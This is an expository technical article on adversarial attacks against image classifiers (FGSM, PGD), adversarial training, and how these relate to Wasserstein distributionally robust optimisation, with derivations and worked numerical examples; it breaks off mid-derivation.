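# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and distributionally robust optimisation: how close is the approximation?

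## Gradient attacks, adversarial training and worst-case objectives

Adversarial attacks are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause a machine-learning model to give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. In adversarial training, a widely used defence, the developer attacks the model during training and fits it to the attacked inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is an older field, rooted in statistics and operations research. It studies how to make decisions when the true probability distribution of the data is unknown, by choosing the option that performs best under the worst distribution in some plausible set.

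An attacker who shifts every data point slightly produces a new data distribution close to the original, so adversarial training looks like an approximate way to solve a distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) problem. Its accuracy as an approximation depends on several separate shortcuts, some of which introduce much more error than others.

### Classifiers, losses and allowed perturbations

A classifier takes an input $x$, here an image whose $n$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and assigns it one of $m$ labels. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes a score for each label, and the highest score decides the prediction. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$. If the correct label is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

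$$L(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_y,$$

which is near zero when the model gives the right label a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to $\theta$ and steps against it, many times over.

The same method gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can use this gradient to choose how to change each pixel to increase the loss.

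An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that lies close to a correctly classified $x$ and that the model gets wrong. "Close" usually means inside a norm ball,

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^n : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to each pixel to $\varepsilon$, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Two image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a common limit is $\varepsilon = 0.3$. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual limit is $8/255$, or eight brightness levels out of 255.

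### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every sample they tried but was too slow to run inside a training loop at scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient computation. Training on the resulting examples cut one MNIST network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. Within a year or so, Huang and co-workers, and separately Shaham and co-workers, had written adversarial training as a min-max problem, still with one-step attacks. Mądry, Makelov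 and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the goal as solving this min-max problem and used many small steps instead of one. In the same year, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, and Staib and Jegelka recast the problem in terms of DRO.

Goodfellow's one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

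$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly $\varepsilon$, up if brightening it raises the loss and down if darkening it does. The rule comes from treating the loss as linear near $x$. A perturbation $\eta$ then adds $\nabla_x L^\top \eta$ to the loss. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the largest possible gain is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which the sign rule attains. If those entries average $g$ in size, the gain is $\varepsilon g n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels, so many individually invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ box for two-class logistic regression. In a deep network, the loss can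 be nonlinear inside the box, so the gradient signs at $x$ may be wrong a short distance away.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with the bending by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. The method is called projected gradient descent, although it ascends the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative loss. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of $2/255$ on CIFAR-10.

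Adversarial training puts one of these attacks inside the ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Run the attack on each of them against the current parameters. This is the inner maximisation.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at the perturbed inputs, holding those inputs fixed, and step against it. This is the outer update.

The attack has to be rerun whenever the parameters change, because a perturbation computed for the old parameters may have little effect on the new ones. Goodfellow's version gave equal weight to the clean and the perturbed loss, while Mądry's trained on perturbed inputs alone. Sinha and colleagues reported that their own procedure took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, which matched other adversarial training methods.

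### The two objectives

Mądry's min-max objective, with $P$ for the distribution that generates the data, is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The worst-case objective is appealing because it does not depend on a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no perturbation in the ball causes a large loss on that input, even one that no known attack can find.

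The DRO objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set, contains the distributions that the decision-maker wants to guard against. The maximum now stands outside the expectation: the adversary picks one whole distribution, not one perturbation per input. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. More recent work often takes $\mathcal{P}$ to be a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, typically the one formed by the observed data.

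That requires a distance between distributions. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a neighbourhood of the observed data contains only reweightings of the existing points, so it excludes adversarial images, which are new points. The literature on attacks uses the Wasserstein distance because it allows probability mass to move to new points.

### Moving mass: the Wasserstein distance

Picture each distribution as a pile of sand, as Kuhn and co-authors do. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much sand goes from each origin to each destination so as to turn the first pile into the second. For a finite order $p\ge 1$ and a ground distance $d$, the Wasserstein distance is

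$$W_p(Q,P) = \inf_{\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

the $p$-th-power average of the distances travelled under the cheapest plan. For $p=\infty$ the average gives way to the longest trip. $W_\infty(Q,P)$ is the smallest number $r$ for which some plan moves no sand further than $r$, apart from a portion of probability zero.

Take four points on a line at 0, 10, 20 and 30, each with a quarter of the mass, and change them in two ways.

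| Change | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The last point moves by 4, the others stay | 1 | 2 | 4 |

$W_1$ is the same for both changes. $W_\infty$ depends only on the farthest distance any mass moves, so it would still be 4 if the point that moves carried a thousandth of the mass. Kuhn and colleagues show that $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ rises. A Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within distance $\delta$ of $P$, therefore shrinks as $p$ rises, and the $W_\infty$ ball is the smallest.

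In classification, the attacker changes images but not their true labels, so Sinha and colleagues set the transport cost of changing a label to infinity.

In the pointwise threat model, which corresponds to $W_\infty$, every input may move by at most $\delta$. In the distributional threat model, which corresponds to $W_p$ with finite $p$, the limit applies to an average, so the attacker can move some inputs further by moving others less. Suppose a model classifies four inputs correctly, and they lie at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.6 from the nearest point where the prediction changes. A pointwise attacker with a limit of 1 can flip only the first two. An attacker whose average movement must stay within 1 can flip all four, because this takes a total movement of slightly more than 3.8 and the limit allows 4. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues,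 2023) describes the distributional model as strictly stronger and notes that the DRO objective coincides with Mądry's at $p=\infty$.

### Five substitutions between the ideal and the practice

What one would like to minimise is the worst-case rate of misclassification over all distributions near the true one:

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\delta}\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\text{the model misclassifies } x\big].$$

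What people run is the three-step loop above. Five substitutions lead from one to the other.

1. **Misclassification becomes a surrogate loss.** The error count is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, so its gradient carries no information. Cross-entropy has a useful gradient, and it bounds the error: a misclassified input has $p_y \le 1/2$ and hence a loss of at least $\log 2$, so the worst-case error rate is at most the worst-case loss divided by $\log 2$. But the perturbation with the highest loss need not be one that changes the label.

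2. **The population becomes the training sample.** Nobody has access to $P$. The trainer uses the empirical distribution, which puts equal mass on each training example, and hopes that robustness there carries over to new data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that even Wasserstein DRO suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training data fails to carry over, because it takes no account of statistical error.

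3. **A set of distributions becomes a ball around each input.** If the ambiguity set was a $W_\infty$ ball to begin with, this changes nothing. If it was a ball of finite order, the substitution discards every attack that overspends on some inputs and saves on others. Bai and colleagues observed that even papers which used the distributional model to motivate their training had gone on to test the trained networks with pointwise attacks.

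4. **The exact maximum becomes a few gradient steps.** Inside the ball the loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, the common building block that replaces negative values with zero. Against this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different points with closely similar losses. This is decent evidence that more of the same will not help much. It is weaker evidence about the true maximum, since a narrow peak that gradient steps rarely reach would not show up, and they acknowledge that such peaks may exist.

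5. **The gradient of the maximum becomes the gradient at the point found.** The worst perturbation depends on $\theta$, and the outer update ignores that dependence. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies doing so when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. Neither holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD. Mądry and co-authors acknowledged the gap and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss did fall steadily during training.

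These errors have different effects. The first, with the factor $\log 2$, overstates the error rate. The fourth understates the worst case, as does the third when $p$ is finite. The second can err in either direction, though a model fitted to a sample usually performs better on that sample than elsewhere. The fifth affects the direction of the update, not the value of the objective. The adversarial training loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the ideal objective.

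### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

Testing a finished model is simpler because the errors have a known sign. An input is robust if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, and the true worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that are robust. A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, since a better attack might succeed. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

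The measured accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell as the attack got stronger, from 87.3% on unmodified test images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 95.6% under FGSM to 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts. The standard test suite AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. This gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but the true value may still be lower.

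A verifier works from the other side. It tries to prove that the correct label keeps the highest score everywhere in the ball, and the share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound:

$$\text{verified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attack-measured accuracy}.$$

If 46 of 100 images survive the best attack and a verifier proves that 30 of them are robust, the true number of robust images is between 30 and 46, and the other 16 survivors are undecided. An exact verifier would decide those 16, but exact verification is NP-hard in general. Faster methods use looser bounds and fail to certify some robust inputs.

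By the same inequality, the loss at the point an attacker finds is at most the loss at the true maximum, so adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the model has become more robust, or because the model has changed in a way that makes high-loss points harder for the attack to find. Mądry and colleagues saw the second outcome when they trained with FGSM at large $\varepsilon$. The networks fitted the FGSM examples but had no resistance to PGD.

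## Theorems that equate adversarial training with distributionally robust optimisation

Fix a model and give the pointwise attacker and the distributional attacker the same limit $\varepsilon$. In 2017 Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that for every order $p$ from 1 to infinity

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

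with equality at $p=\infty$. This holds for every $\theta$, so at $p=\infty$ the parameters that minimise one side also minimise the other. Mądry's min-max objective is therefore already a DRO problem, before anyone approximates anything.

### The proof for the $W_\infty$ ball

The labels stay fixed, as in Sinha and colleagues' set-up, where changing a label has infinite transport cost. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, do the same, so any $Q$ at a finite distance from $P$ has the same share of each label as $P$. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, get the same effect by perturbing the distribution of images separately for each class.

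Write $v(x,y)$ for the highest loss that the model incurs anywhere in $B_\varepsilon(x)$ when the true label is $y$.

1. Take any $Q$ in the $W_\infty$ ball. Some transport plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving an image further than $\varepsilon$ or changing its label.
2. Under that plan each image $x$ lands inside $B_\varepsilon(x)$, where the loss is at most $v(x,y)$. Averaging over the plan gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le\mathbb{E}_P[v]$.
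3. Now build one particular $Q$. For each example pick a point $T(x,y)$ in the ball where the loss equals $v(x,y)$, and send all the mass at $x$ there.
4. No image has moved further than $\varepsilon$, so this $Q$ lies in the $W_\infty$ ball, and its expected loss is exactly $\mathbb{E}_P[v]$.

Steps 1 and 2 show that the DRO value is at most the pointwise value, and steps 3 and 4 show that it is at least the pointwise value, so the two are equal. Under $W_\infty$, the limit on how far one image can be perturbed does not depend on how the others are perturbed, so an attacker gains nothing by planning the perturbations jointly instead of attacking each image separately.

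Steps 3 and 4 also prove the inequality for finite $p$, because if no image moves further than $\varepsilon$, the $p$-th power mean of the distances moved is at most $\varepsilon$.

### Measurability conditions

The proof is complete for a finite training set and a continuous loss. When $P$ spreads over a continuum of images, the proof also needs $v$ and $T$ to be measurable. The function $v$ is a maximum over uncountably many points, which is not automatically measurable, and its expectation exists only if it is. If the map $T$ is not measurable, moving mass along it may not yield a probability distribution. Staib and Jegelka state no conditions that guarantee the measurability of either.

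Counterexamples exist, although they are unusual. Probability theory usually works with Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeated complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog showed that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a Borel set whose expansion by $\varepsilon$ (all points within $\varepsilon$ of some point in the set) is not Borel. If a classifier assigned the wrong label exactly on such a set, the probability that an attacker succeeds would be undefined under the usual definitions. Using the larger class of universally measurable sets solves this problem, since every Borel probability measure extends to them. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves that if the loss is universally measurable, so is its supremum over a ball, which is the worst-case loss.

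With that repair in place, Pydi and Jog proved the following.

| Loss as a function of the image | Result |
|---|---|
| Borel measurable | The pointwise worst case equals the $W_\infty$ DRO value |
| Upper semi-continuous | Equality holds, and a single map of images reaches the worst case |
| Error count of a two-class model with a Borel decision region | Equality holds, and a single map of images reaches the worst case |

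A function is upper semi-continuous if its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby, so every continuous function qualifies. The existence of a single map matters because an attacker might also randomise, sending one image to several places with different probabilities. Pydi and Jog showed that randomising gives the attacker no advantage when the loss is upper semi-continuous.

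These conditions do not restrict the models people train. A ReLU network with cross-entropy loss is continuous in its input, so the second row of the table covers it. Weigand and colleagues assume a continuously differentiable loss, which a ReLU network lacks, but continuity is enough for the step of their proof that supplies a measurable $T$. The conditions matter more in theoretical work that lets a classifier be an arbitrary set, where, according to Pydi and Jog, neglecting them had led to incorrect proofs.

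### The same radius gives larger balls as $p$ falls

Wasserstein balls grow as $p$ falls, so for finite $p$ the inequality can be strict. To see why they grow, take the cheapest transport plan for $W_2$. The square of the mean distance never exceeds the mean of the squared distance, by Jensen's inequality, so $W_1\le W_2$. The mean squared distance under any plan is at most the square of its longest trip, so $W_2\le W_\infty$. For the same radius,

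$$\{Q: W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon\}\;\subseteq\;\{Q: W_2(Q,P)\le\varepsilon\}\;\subseteq\;\{Q: W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The $W_2$ ball allows every perturbation that the pointwise constraint allows, and more, so a model's worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as its pointwise worst-case loss. A low loss over the ball therefore guarantees a low pointwise loss, but the converse does not hold.

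Suppose a model correctly classifies two equally likely points that lie 0.5 and 1.3 from the decision boundary. The radius is 1.

- The pointwise attacker can flip the near point only, since 1.3 is more than 1.
- The $W_2$ attacker can flip both. The mean squared distance is $(0.25+1.69)/2=0.97$, which leaves a little of the budget over.
- The $W_1$ attacker can flip both as well, at a mean distance of 0.9.

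If the far point is moved out to 1.4, the mean squared distance for flipping both points rises to 1.105, which exceeds the budget of 1. The $W_2$ attacker can still move part of the far point's mass. Flipping the near point uses 0.125 of the budget, and the remaining 0.875 is enough to move a mass of $0.875/1.96\approx0.446$ across a distance of 1.4. The worst-case error rate is then about 94.6%, compared with 50% for the pointwise attacker and 100% for the $W_1$ attacker.

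Splitting a point in this way has no counterpart in an ordinary attack, which turns one image into one image. Staib and Jegelka drew on earlier work by Gao and Kleywegt to show that it hardly matters for large samples. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance and no point moves further than $D$, then forbidding splits lowers the worst-case loss over $n$ examples by at most $KD/n$. The finite-$p$ attacker then solves

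$$\max_{\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,\tilde x_i,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d(\tilde x_i,x_i)^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

The constraint applies to all the examples jointly. As $p$ grows, it penalises long moves more heavily, and in the limit no example may move further than $\varepsilon$.

Staib and Jegelka tested this on MNIST with a training method that stores a separate budget for each example and lets the budgets diverge under the shared constraint. All budgets started at 0.1. As they raised $p$ from 2 to 3, 4 and then 7, the learned budgets clustered around 0.1, and the trained model behaved increasingly like one trained with FGSM.

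In the same experiments, the model trained on iterated FGSM made fewer errors against an iterated pointwise attack than the DRO-trained models did. Staib and Jegelka suggested that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that a model trained to resist a stronger attacker may lose some pointwise robustness as a trade-off. Both explanations are compatible with the inclusion of the balls, which ranks two attackers on one fixed model, not two models from different training runs.

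### Losses that depend on the clean and the perturbed input

Some defences use a loss that compares the model's output on a perturbed image with its output on the original. This loss does not fit the DRO objective as written so far, because a distribution $Q$ of perturbed images does not specify which original each one came from. That information is available in a transport plan, which pairs original images with perturbed ones.

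Bai and colleagues credit Bui and co-workers (2022) with a criterion that covers several such defences at once, and restate it in terms of transport plans:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[J_\theta(x,y,x',y')\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over plans that start from $P$ and stay within the budget, and $J_\theta$ may depend on both the clean example $(x,y)$ and the perturbed example $(x',y')$. If $J_\theta=L(\theta,x',y')$, it depends only on the perturbed example, and setting $p=\infty$ then gives Mądry's objective, which training on PGD examples approximates.

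TRADES, a method that Zhang and co-workers published in 2019, balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the model's vector of class probabilities, and let $\Delta$ measure how far two such vectors differ. Set

$$J_\theta(x,y,x',y')=L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\Delta\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term does not involve $x'$, so the attacker can only influence the second. At $p=\infty$ the four-step proof above applies with this loss in place of $L$, and the criterion becomes the TRADES objective:

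$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\Delta\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The attacker here looks for the image that changes the prediction most, regardless of the true label. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy the developer will give up for stable predictions. The loss in MART, a method by Wang and co-workers, also compares the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, and it gives this comparison more weight when the model assigns low probability to the correct label of the clean image.

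In the restated criterion, Bai and colleagues constrain only the distribution of perturbed examples, which has to lie in the Wasserstein ball around $P$. This is too loose to recover TRADES, because a plan could meet the condition by pairing a photograph of a cat with an unaltered photograph of a dog, which would make $\Delta$ large without any perturbation. The limit has to apply to each pair, so that $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the $x$ it came from.

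Optimising over plans also has a technical advantage. The Wasserstein distance is defined by a minimisation over plans, which makes it awkward to use inside a larger optimisation problem. *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023) studies a version that penalises the attacker for movement instead of imposing a fixed limit. Taking the plan as the variable makes the transport cost linear in the plan. The exact problem is still hard to solve. Bai and colleagues call training on the plain Wasserstein objective computationally infeasible in practice, and training on the extended one even more so.

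### Why reweighting cannot represent perturbed images

Much of the DRO literature outside adversarial robustness measures the distance between distributions with an $f$-divergence. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big)\Big],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the weight of each point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the case $f(t)=t\log t$, and its restriction to reweightings of existing points comes from this ratio: no factor turns a weight of zero into a positive one.

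The model correctly classifies the two earlier points, at distances 0.5 and 1.3, so its error rate is zero however an attacker divides the weight between them. The error rate would still be zero if both points were very close to the boundary but on the correct side, because an attacker who can only reweight points cannot move them across it.

Some $f$-divergences, such as total variation, do allow mass on new points. They add a fixed amount per unit of new mass, wherever it lies. Moving mass from a training image to one that differs by a single brightness level therefore increases the divergence as much as moving it to an image of pure noise, so the ball does not account for the size of a perturbation. A Wasserstein ball does, because the Wasserstein distance depends on how far the mass moves.

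Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, cite a related result by Hu and co-workers that DRO with an $f$-divergence set yields the same classifiers as ordinary minimisation of the training error. This happens because the loss on each point takes only two values, one for a correct classification and one for an error. The attacker therefore does the most damage by shifting weight from correctly classified points to misclassified ones, and the amount of damage depends only on the ordinary error rate. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

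### Wasserstein DRO and the margin

With a Wasserstein ball the choice of classifier does change. Ho-Nguyen and Wright study the worst-case probability of misclassification over a $W_1$ ball around a finite dataset. They define the margin of a point as its distance to the nearest place where the model gets it wrong. Let $e$ be the share of points that the model already misclassifies, and $\eta$ the smallest margin among the rest. For a small enough radius they prove that

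$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\Pr_Q[\text{error}]=e+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}.$$

The attacker uses the whole budget $\varepsilon$ on the correctly classified point nearest the boundary, at distance $\eta$, and moves a mass of $\varepsilon/\eta$ across it. To make the sum of the ordinary error and this mass small, the learner must first minimise the ordinary error and then, among the classifiers that achieve this, maximise $\eta$. This is the maximum-margin principle behind the support vector machine, extended to data that no classifier in the chosen family separates perfectly.

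For example, classifier A might have margins of 0.5 and 1.3 on two equally likely points, while classifier B has a margin of 0.8 on both. At a radius of 0.1, a pointwise attacker cannot flip either point for either classifier, so the pointwise objective with an error count is the same for both. The $W_1$ attacker reaches an error rate of $0.1/0.5=20\%$ on A and $0.1/0.8=12.5\%$ on B, so B is better under DRO. At a radius of 0.8, A is better under DRO, because the $W_1$ attacker can flip both of B's points but only about 92% of A's mass. This agrees with Ho-Nguyen and Wright's description of the solution for larger radii, which maximises the average of some fraction of the smallest margins.

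The small-radius theorem applies to any family of classifiers, and linear ones allow an explicit formula. Let the labels be $\pm1$ and let the classifier predict the sign of $w^\top x+b$. Wasserstein duality then turns the DRO problem into

$$\min_{w,b}\;\varepsilon\|w\|_*+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\min\big\{1,\max\{0,\,1-y(w^\top x+b)\}\big\}\Big],$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures how far an input moves ($\ell_1$ if the attack uses $\ell_\infty$). The expression inside the expectation is the ramp loss. It is the support vector machine's hinge loss with a ceiling of 1, so a single badly mislabelled point cannot dominate the fit. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments on data with mislabelled points, this objective held up better than the hinge loss. The ceiling makes the problem non-convex, yet standard descent methods appeared to reach the global minimum on their test distributions,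 and for spherically symmetric distributions they proved that the problem has no other stationary point. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep networks.

### The exact maximum and the point an attack returns

Every result above concerns the exact inner maximum. FGSM and PGD return some point $A(x,y)$ in the ball, and the loss there may be lower. Moving each image to $A(x,y)$ still produces a distribution inside the $W_\infty$ ball, so the attack supplies one end of a chain:

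$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,A(x,y),y)\big]\;\le\;\sup_{W_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\sup_{W_2\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\sup_{W_1\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L].$$

The equivalence theorem does not bound the first gap. Weigand and colleagues prove that, for a loss with a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, the iterates of the iterated attack converge, along a suitable sequence of step sizes shrinking to zero, to a curve along which the loss increases as fast as possible given a limit on the curve's speed. Such a curve can end at a local maximum well below the global one.

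The gap between the loss an attack finds and the $W_\infty$ DRO value can be as wide as the threat model permits. Suppose a network's loss is exactly flat in a tiny neighbourhood of every training image and rises steeply beyond it. The gradient at each image is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged and the attacked loss equals the clean loss. The network's pointwise worst-case loss still equals its $W_\infty$ DRO value, but both are far higher than the attacked loss.

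## Theorems that derive the fast gradient attack as a first-order solution

FGSM comes close to the exact inner maximisation when the ball is small enough for the loss to be almost linear, because the gradient at the image then determines nearly all of the change in loss within the ball. This can be proved for a single image and for whole distributions. Except for linear classifiers, the guarantees hold only in the limit of small radii or with an error that grows with the curvature of the loss.

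### The best perturbation for a linear loss

Fix an image $x$ with label $y$ and write $g=\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)$. For a small perturbation $\eta$,

$$L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+g^\top\eta.$$

The largest value of $g^\top\eta$ subject to $\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, where the dual norm is

$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le1}g^\top v.$$

Take an image with two pixels, the gradient $(3,-4)$ and the radius $0.1$.

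| Norm limiting the perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Best perturbation | Rise in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$: $3+4=7$ | $(0.1,-0.1)$ | 0.7 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$: $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ | $(0.06,-0.08)$ | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$: $\max(3,4)=4$ | $(0,-0.1)$ | 0.4 |

The $\ell_\infty$ row is FGSM, where each pixel has its own limit. Under $\ell_2$ the pixels share one budget, and the best perturbation is a step along the gradient itself. Under $\ell_1$ the attacker puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest gradient entry.

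The sign rule ignores the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 3. This is correct for a linear loss, but when the loss is curved, tiny gradients are the most likely to change sign before the step ends.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks are nearly linear. ReLU networks and similar designs behave largely linearly because that makes them easier to train. As evidence, they cited the success of FGSM, which with $\varepsilon=0.1$ made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of a preprocessed CIFAR-10 test set, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. This error rate shows that the linear step reaches harmful points. It is weaker evidence that the loss is linear all the way there, and it doesn't show whether the ball contains worse points.

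### Linear classifiers, where FGSM is exact

Suppose the labels $y$ are $\pm1$ and the model predicts the sign of $w^\top x+b$. The signed score $s=y(w^\top x+b)$ is then positive when the prediction is right. Let the loss be $\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ has a negative derivative everywhere, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$.

1. A perturbation changes $s$ by $y\,w^\top\eta$, which is never lower than $-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ ball.
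2. Since $\phi$ decreases, the loss is highest where $s$ is lowest, so the inner maximum is $\phi(s-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)$.
3. The input gradient is $\phi'(s)\,y\,w$. Because $\phi'(s)$ is negative, FGSM moves the image to $x-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, and this lowers $s$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

FGSM therefore reaches the exact maximum at any radius. The same point has the lowest signed score in the ball, so FGSM also flips the label whenever some allowed perturbation can. However, the derivative of the loss must be nonzero. The hinge loss $\max\{0,1-s\}$ is flat for $s>1$, so FGSM leaves a confidently classified image unchanged even if a large enough perturbation would incur a loss.

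Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$. Because the attack is exact for this model, the 99% is the worst-case error rate on those images and not just a lower bound on it. (Their printed formula for the adversarial logistic loss multiplies $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ by $y$, which is correct only for $y=1$.)

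The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ resembles an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, but it sits inside the loss. Once the model classifies an image with a large $s$, the loss is nearly flat and the term has almost no effect, whereas an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty stays the same size however confident the model becomes. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.25$ worked well, while an $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% training error.

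With three or more classes, FGSM is not always exact, even when the scores are linear. The gradient of the cross-entropy averages the directions towards all the wrong labels, weighted by their current probabilities. At a large radius, the attacker may do better by moving the image towards a single wrong label. The loss is still convex in the image, so FGSM always increases it by at least the $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ that the linear formula predicts.

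An attack can find the exact worst point even when the linear formula gives a poor estimate of the loss there. For the logistic loss with $s=3$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=2$, the clean loss is 0.049, and FGSM raises it to the true maximum of 0.313. The linear estimate of that maximum is only 0.143, because the logistic loss steepens as $s$ falls.

### The first-order theorem for Wasserstein balls

In the distributional threat model, the attacker must also decide how far to move each image. Let $\eta$ denote the perturbation of each image, and let $q$ satisfy $1/p+1/q=1$. To first order, the gain in expected loss obeys

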